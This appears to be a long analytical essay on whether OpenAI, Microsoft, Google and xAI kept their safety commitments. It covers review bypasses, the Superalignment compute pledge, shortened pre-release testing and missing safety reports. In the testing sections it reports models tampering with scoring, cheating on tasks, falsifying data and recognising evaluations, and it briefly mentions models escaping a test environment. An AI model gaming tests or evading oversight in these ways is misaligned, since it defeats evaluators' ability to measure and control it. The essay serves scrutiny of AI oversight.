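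When Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court whether he was trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so." Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). These replies were general, and he did not address the three enhancements in either answer. OpenAI's statement when Kokotajlo went public in 2024 was similarly broad. The company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

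The charge about the enhancements is plausible but unproven. Toner asked for documents rather than relying on memory, but they are not public. Altman might have misremembered, or assumed that two pending approvals were a formality. Murati's testimony makes an innocent mistake somewhat less likely, because she describes a second time Altman overstated what had been cleared with the same safety board. However, both women had fallen out with him. Toner voted to dismiss him, and Murati left in 2024 to start her own AI company.

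If the charge is true, it bears on the board's ability to oversee safety as well as on Altman's honesty. The directors did not sit on the Deployment Safety Board, so they relied on others to tell them what it had decided. They learned about the India test by chance, and about the enhancements because Toner happened to ask for the paperwork.

### A review that a partner could bypass

Nobody has shown that the Indian test did serious harm. Microsoft says the test was small, and it used an early version of the model. The worst reply on record from the tests in India is a string of insults, which may not have come from GPT-4. One could reasonably say that two companies working out a new procedure made a mistake with few consequences, approved the test afterwards, and improved. Toner herself testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to TechYes'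 *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Microsoft says GPT-4 passed a review before Bing's public launch in February 2023.

Campbell's point about precedent still holds, and the low stakes arguably strengthen it. When Microsoft ran the Indian test, ChatGPT had not yet started a race to release chatbots and the public was not waiting for the product, so a few weeks' delay for a review would probably have cost the company very little. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant quoted by Semafor, called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies to make great financial sacrifices that no law requires, but this review would not have required one. If a company skips a review when delay would cost it little, outsiders have little reason to expect one when a rival is about to launch. The best counterargument is that people often skip procedures because the stakes look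 low, and are more careful when they look high. The review before the February launch is some evidence for this. However, if Kokotajlo is right that the safety board had heard about Bing's strange behaviour in India, that review did not stop Microsoft from launching with a known fault.

A few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to the Wall Street Journal report, which the Lokmat Times also carried. Microsoft's staff were supposed to get the board's approval, but they could still run a model if they forgot or didn't bother. OpenAI could have made the review much harder to avoid by handing over each new model only after the board had cleared it, though Microsoft's engineers would then have had less time to build products around it.

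OpenAI was also in a weak position to punish a breach. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and in 2023, within months of the test, Microsoft invested $10 billion in it. Half of the safety board's authority also came from Microsoft. The board approved the test retroactively, and there is no public sign that anyone at either company was penalised.

By the criteria set out at the start, Microsoft broke the two companies' rule in India rather than reinterpreting it, since its second statement did not argue that a small trial fell short of a "first release". In the February launch, by contrast, Microsoft did broadly what a reader of the Standard would have expected. It tested the chatbot, opened it to a limited group and restricted it when problems appeared. But the Standard was little help in predicting how badly the chatbot could behave and still be released. It was more useful to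 know that Microsoft, unlike Google, had little search advertising to lose.

The public learned about the breach about eighteen months after it happened, and only because Kokotajlo was willing to talk. He had refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million. Before that, the best public source on the safety board was Microsoft's 2023 paper, which correctly reported that the board had reviewed GPT-4. But it did not mention India, and readers would have assumed that the review took place before the first users had access.

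## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down the page, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

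Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who was already the company's head of alignment. According to the April 2026 New Yorker article that Zvi quotes, Altman had talked about endowing a prize before he began to argue for an in-house team in the spring of 2023. The magazine estimated that the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars.

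The team's plan depended on having a lot of computing power. Developers mostly align models by having people judge their answers, which stops working once a model is much smarter than its judges. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". It planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Almost all of this work involves training or running large models, so researchers could not test their ideas without chips.

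### How much OpenAI owed

The pledge was unusually specific, but it left unclear how much compute the team would receive each year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and so had to provide 20 units by July 2027. It could supply 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first two years, 2 in the third and 16 in the fourth. Both schedules would fulfill the pledge, but the second would leave the team with very little compute for three years.

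OpenAI's total compute would also grow. The table assumes it was 100 units in the first year and tripled every year after. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of OpenAI's actual compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Even schedule | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
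| Late schedule | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 16 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

Anyone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute would have expected 800 units, forty times what the pledge's wording required. Many people probably understood the pledge that way. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying that the effort would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). His tweet left out the limit to compute "secured to date".

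In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that OpenAI never told the team which schedule applied. Kahn's source mentioned 5% a year, a schedule that left most of the compute to the fourth year, and, most generously, 20% in each of the four years. The last is plausible because chips keep working after the first year. If all the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year, a fifth of them, reserved for four years, would supply 20 units a year and 80 in total. The word "secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

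### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune.

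In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, much as people might one day have to control a superintelligent system. But one source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, until "we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike later joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, which is some reason to treat his account with caution. But he had led the team, and his account matches the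 anonymous ones.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The team had only about 25 members when it closed, so some of these people may also have spoken to Kahn, and the two articles may not be independent.

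In the example, 1–2% of the first year's total is 1 or 2 units. That is well short of the 5 units on the even schedule, but as much as the late schedule requires. If OpenAI's total had tripled by the time the team closed, 1–2% would be 3 to 6 units, about what the even schedule requires. So the figure can't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, particularly as it leaves out any relevant work by other teams. If the figure is accurate, though, the team had far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

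The complaint about old hardware is also hard to interpret. A fifth of the chips supplies less than a fifth of the computing power if those chips are the slowest. But the pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and those chips would become the oldest as the company bought more.

Murati's reported answer to Leike is more damaging than the percentage. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to her about the team's compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been planning to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, she could have told him so. OpenAI also kept refusing the team's requests for more compute while the team was far below the promised amount, which the company had little reason to do if it intended to reach that amount.

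### OpenAI's later reading of the pledge

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. VentureBeat reported in August that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had reaffirmed the pledge in a reply that described it as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team. Altman posted on 1 August that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Dataconomy (2024).

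The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", and the longer version of the pledge committed the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to a particular team, so the Superalignment team had no exclusive claim to it. But the announcement separated that problem from the rest of OpenAI's safety work, describing the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

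If all of that counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing and needed to do to sell its products. The pledge's original wording is consistent with an interpretation between Kwon's and the team's, in which the compute was for aligning superintelligence, regardless of who did the work.

The period and the amount also changed. Kwon's letter kept the limit to resources that OpenAI "had secured" but replaced the four years with "a multi-year period", which has no clear end. Altman's post left out the limit. Taken literally, the post raised the commitment in the example from 20 units to as much as 800, though he probably meant only to restate the old promise. Because OpenAI answered yes to the senators, their follow-up question about the actual percentage no longer applied, and the company's reply on the pledge gave no figure for the compute that safety research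 had received.

OpenAI reinterpreted its pledge, keeping the 20% figure but broadening the work it covered. The company could have announced that it now preferred to spend the compute on other safety work, but it maintained that it had meant this all along. That claim is hard to accept because the announcement of the pledge distinguished between the two kinds of work.

### Why the team went short

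The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI's products needed the computing power, since OpenAI made the pledge only seven months after releasing ChatGPT. Researchers on the team believed that the company was reserving its better hardware for work that made money, though OpenAI disputes this. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he resigned in the same month that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o through its safety tests. But none of these accounts includes a message in which a manager denied the team chips because of a rival or a launch, so the evidence of competitive pressure is weaker than for Google's release of Bard.

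The board crisis of November 2023 also hurt the team. Sutskever, who sat on the nonprofit board, voted to dismiss Altman and told him of the decision. After OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" taking part. Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Some reports said he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work and that he had been its only member with enough influence to secure compute for it. Five sources said that the compute shortage got worse after the crisis.

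One source disagreed, saying that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, since a shortage can start early and then get worse. But if the source is right, the crisis cannot have been the original cause. Murati reportedly said that the commitment had never been realistic, which supports the earlier date of July 2023. The crisis more likely deprived the team of Sutskever, its best advocate. The team should not have had to depend on him. A fixed reservation of compute would have stayed in place without him, but under a quarterly budget somebody had to win the argument for compute again every three months.

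OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the research. Replying to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Some outsiders thought closing the separate team made sense. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the superalignment team apart from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could set the two groups against each other.

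This is a reasonable argument for moving the researchers, but not for denying them compute while the team existed. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI told the senators that the pledge still stood.

The crisis also affected oversight. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who revealed the Indian test, already had worries, and said this "sort of sealed the deal" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Rosie Campbell testified in May 2026 that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In late May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Altman was one of its four members, so he helped oversee his own decisions as chief executive.

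### The teams that followed

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining Superalignment members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Some went to teams where they could do similar work, but many safety researchers left OpenAI. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder, who also joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

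In October OpenAI disbanded Campbell's team, AGI Readiness. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, saying that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he also blamed some of the industry's corner-cutting on the difficulty of making credible safety commitments and checking them. The parting was fairly friendly. OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence.

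A month earlier, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The loss for technical research was probably small, since promoting a mission is different from running alignment experiments.

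The changes in summer 2026 affected more central work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July as OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

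OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks and that nobody seems to have lost a job, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. This matters because specialists in separate groups may each assess their own risk well while nobody is responsible for judging a model as a whole.

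A list of closed teams can understate OpenAI's safety work. An employee who posts as roon wrote in 2026 that his alignment team is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". He said it looks for deceptive behaviour and supervises models' written reasoning, much as the Superalignment team had done. He thinks teams usually close because of the people in them, not because the company has abandoned the work. Zvi agreed that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment research, but thought most of it improved current models and did not amount to a serious plan for superintelligence. Roon has an interest in defending his team and gave no figures, but he is in a position to know.

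If he is right, OpenAI may already have supplied the 20% it literally promised. The original four years run until July 2027, and in the example the company could supply all 20 units owed with less than 1% of its fourth-year compute. But the Superalignment team could have used that compute in 2023 and 2024, when it had experiments it could not run. Leike told the New Yorker that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI benefited from announcing it whether or not it supplied the compute. In July 2023, a forecast of the team's first year based only on how badly OpenAI needed its chips would have been more accurate than one that trusted the pledge.

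## Shorter safety testing before OpenAI's releases

OpenAI promised the White House that it would red-team major new models, and promised in its Preparedness Framework not to release a model whose risk score was too high. Neither promise set a minimum testing period, so OpenAI could keep both while testing a model for only a few days.

### Why testing takes time

In some tests, a computer can ask a model thousands of questions about biology or hacking and grade the answers overnight. But a low score may only mean that the testers have not yet learned how to get the model to perform at its best. In a process called elicitation, they try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, let it make many attempts, and improve the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model work through a long task in steps.

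In September 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures whether AI systems could do dangerous work on their own, ran short of time to draw out the full abilities of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published testing periods that an AI model compiled and the blogger miclchen spot-checked, gives METR's testing period as six days. Small changes to the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and take actions, raised its scores substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's abilities.

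Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal does not show whether the model could answer if someone got around its safety training. OpenAI therefore trains "helpful-only" versions for testing. In its system card for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, OpenAI reported asking the model long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The versions intended for release refused every question about operational planning, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% at every stage.

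Trials with people are slower still. To find out whether a model would help a novice, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give the model to some of them and compare how both groups perform, sometimes in a laboratory. If any of these tests reveals a problem, the developer needs time to fix it. A fix often means more training, which changes the model, so testers should then repeat at least some of their work.

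### Three releases compared

| Release | Testing time | Testers | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Outside experts and OpenAI staff | Early versions, then versions with unfinished safeguards |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week (nine days in another account) for the Preparedness Framework's tests; about two and a half months for outside experts | OpenAI's preparedness team, hired evaluators and outside experts | The new model for the framework's tests; various unfinished versions for the outside experts |
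| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers; 15 days or three weeks for METR | OpenAI staff, METR and other outside groups, British and American government institutes | Earlier versions for METR; earlier versions and launch candidates for outside groups generally |

Comparing the six months for GPT-4 with the week for GPT-4o overstates the drop in testing time, because the two figures measure different things. The six months is how long outside experts had with GPT-4, before OpenAI had written its framework, while the week covers only the framework's tests of GPT-4o. According to miclchen, outside experts could use versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, so they had about ten weeks before the launch and kept testing for about six weeks after it.

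Even if one compares only outside testers' access, the time fell from six months for GPT-4 to two and a half months for GPT-4o, and then to two or three weeks for METR's work on o3. The models became much more capable over those two years.

### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024, and the preparedness team had to finish its tests by then. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post, whose July 2024 investigation the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous people described the pressure to hurry. A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the tests but confirmed that they took place in a single week.

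OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to announce first. But nobody quoted in the investigation said OpenAI chose the date because of the conference, so the evidence that competition shortened these tests is circumstantial.

The team did prepare for the short week. Its representative realised that time would be tight, and in April he agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises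 OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time for its review.

The representative said that a week was enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Afterwards, the representative said, the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She added that the company had initially held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may be why outside experts were still testing in June.

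The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because managers find it easier to accept a bad test result if they can respond without cancelling the launch. But it could only help if the team found the problem within the week. It also protected the launch date as much as the public, since OpenAI would have responded to a bad result by launching a different model on 13 May.

Most of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new framework as an afterthought on the first major model it covered. Rosie Campbell later made much the same objection to the Indian test of GPT-4. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been describing earlier products.

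OpenAI kept its White House promise in this case, since it tested the model and had not promised to test for any particular length of time. Held then promised that the company would allocate more time to the process in future. She did not say how much, but a reader could reasonably have expected the preparedness team to get more than a week for the next major model.

### The o3 tests

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to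 keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. These accounts are more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything known about GPT-4o, although they come from anonymous sources rather than documents.

The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Further training can add abilities or change how the model responds to a dangerous request, so testing a checkpoint gives only indirect evidence about the released model.

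OpenAI's system card addresses part of this complaint. The company tested o3 throughout its training and ran a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. It reported giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates. But METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI described only the automated tests as part of its final check, so the slower tests may have missed changes made late in training.

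METR's work took 15 days by OpenAI's count and "only three weeks" by METR's own. METR wrote that this was "a relatively short time", that it had used only simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, which required making a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

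METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, and nobody has shown that longer tests would have changed the decision to release it. More time would have been most valuable in biology. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have triggered stronger safeguards under its framework. A few weeks of better elicitation could change the result when a model is that close to a threshold.

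If the eight people were right about OpenAI's staff, the company broke Held's promise within a year. This is uncertain because OpenAI published no schedule for its own tests, and some groups may have had much longer than others. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025, and had at least twice as long with o3. The promise was also too vague to show whether OpenAI kept it. If OpenAI had said how many days its preparedness team would get with a launch candidate, anyone on the team could have said whether they got that long.

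### What automation can and cannot shorten

OpenAI's main defence was that it had automated much of its testing, and automation explains part of the change. When experts began probing GPT-4 for weaknesses in 2022, they had few ready-made tests and had to work out what to look for. By 2025, OpenAI could rerun the same tests on each new model. For instance, it had already paid 19 PhD scientists to answer one set of laboratory questions, and could compare each new model's score with theirs.

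Automated tests also get faster with more computing power. One part of the automated attacks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time. That would take just over four days on 2,000 chips, while no company could hire enough people to do the same work in a week.

A related argument is that successive models are more alike than they used to be. If a new model is a modest update of one that testers know well, they can concentrate on the differences. OpenAI did some of this with o3, asking outside testers to compare its answers with those of GPT-4o and o1 without telling them which model wrote which. The argument is good for small updates but weaker for o3, whose abilities exceeded METR's projections from earlier models. Developers also can't know how alike two models are until they have tested the new one.

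Automation does little to speed up deciding what a score means. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task must take a human before GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that June, fails at it half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

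Refusals create a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, as a precaution, the score was 90%. Experts scored 80%, so Astra was either well below them or above them, depending on how refusals were counted. In another biology test, some checkpoints inferred from a setting's name, which included "single_true", that each puzzle had exactly one right answer. OpenAI found the flaw by analysing transcripts of the models' work.

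Some tests are also getting longer because the models can work for longer. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without suggesting how. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. More chips would not necessarily have shortened either attempt, since each step depended on the ones before it.

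Tests involving people are still the slowest. OpenAI has a reasonable way to avoid waiting for them, which is to assume that the model is dangerous. It gave Astra the safeguards its framework requires for a high biological risk, while noting that laboratory studies might later show that the model did not need them. The Carnegie Endowment recommended this approach for companies that cannot wait for a slow study. A company can then safely skip some tests of a model's capabilities, provided it spends enough time testing the safeguards.

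### Outside testers' access after o3

OpenAI gave outsiders more time with its next major model, GPT-5. METR received access four weeks before the model's release in August 2025. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that better access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods of evaluation.

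The improvement did not last, as far as the published figures show. METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had eight days in April 2026 to test two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

METR did not publish how long it had for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but its access had improved. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, and a version without the usual safety restrictions. It also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information.

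Outside testers had little time with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Apollo found Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But at one setting, about 41% of samples included reasoning that it might be in a test. Given this awareness of testing and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Britain's AI Security Institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks.

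Anthropic also kept outside testing short, giving the British institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Apollo declined to formally assess that model because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. For many other models that outsiders tested before release, nobody disclosed how long the testing took, so miclchen cautions that the known figures may not be typical. But they suggest that the pressure to test quickly affects the whole industry, since a company that gave outsiders a month with every finished model would also give its rivals an extra month to work on theirs.

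Astra's case is odd because OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI spent that time mainly on its own work, and it did not have a near-final model until most of that work was done. To give Apollo a month with the near-final model, OpenAI would have had to finish it and then wait.

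## Models released without the promised safety reports

Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a safety report, even though publishing test results should cost a company much less than running the tests.

### What the companies had promised to publish

In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Such testing has to happen before release, so a company that kept this promise would have had most of the report's contents on launch day.

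Google and others made a similar promise in October 2023, when they agreed to follow the G7's voluntary code. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeated the promise to "publicly report" what models can and cannot do. They also required companies to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders helped assess the risks. AGORA's copy shows that the Seoul commitments applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a wider scope than the original White House text had. xAI signed only the Seoul commitments.

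Like the White House text, the Seoul text set no deadline for publishing a report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety, and that by calling the model "state-of-the-art", Google had placed it within the scope of the White House commitments.

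*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". None had appeared when Fortune published the article a week later. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". She said Google meant to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had days earlier opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users to get it "into more people's hands asap".

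Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, which by then it was calling a "preview". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave exact benchmark scores for Gemini and five rival models, but reported the results of its automated safety tests only as changes from an older Gemini model. Violations of Google's content policies in text, for example, were down by 3.6%. Without the older model's score, readers could not tell how often the new one broke the rules. Google also wrote that it had run the dangerous-capability tests in its safety framework, but left out the results. The main safety limitations it listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

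Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called this documentation "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April, Google published a 17-page update with the missing results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

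On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timeline for future reports, and name the outsiders who tested each model. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It also told TIME that Apollo Research, two other firms and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that the institute had received the model only after its release.

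The letter's strongest criticism was about outside testers. Journalists had asked in early April whether any government had tested the model, and Google took almost five months to answer, though it had promised in Seoul to address that question. The complaint that the British institute should have had the model earlier is weaker. In Seoul, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the text defined a company's home government by where it is headquartered, which for Google means the United States.

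Google reinterpreted its promise to publish a safety report. It did publish one, and there was no deadline, but Google could justify the delay only by treating a model available to hundreds of millions of people as not yet properly released.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models, with a system card, on 16 April.

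GPT-4.1 was still a considerable advance on some of OpenAI's earlier models. It beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*), and in OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI at first offered it only to software developers. It later added the model to ChatGPT because users asked for it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*.

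On a literal reading, OpenAI kept its White House promise when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, because the promise covered only models more powerful overall than everything else on the market. But people who expected a system card with every major OpenAI model did not get one for GPT-4.1. The o3 system card gave readers a rough idea of the most that GPT-4.1, a weaker model, could probably do. It was much less informative about how readily GPT-4.1 would refuse dangerous requests or mislead users, because a weaker model can behave worse than a stronger one.

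xAI offered no such argument. It presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Elon Musk called the model "better than Ph.D. level" in an hour-long demonstration. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", which the presenters did not mention, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI published no system card and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

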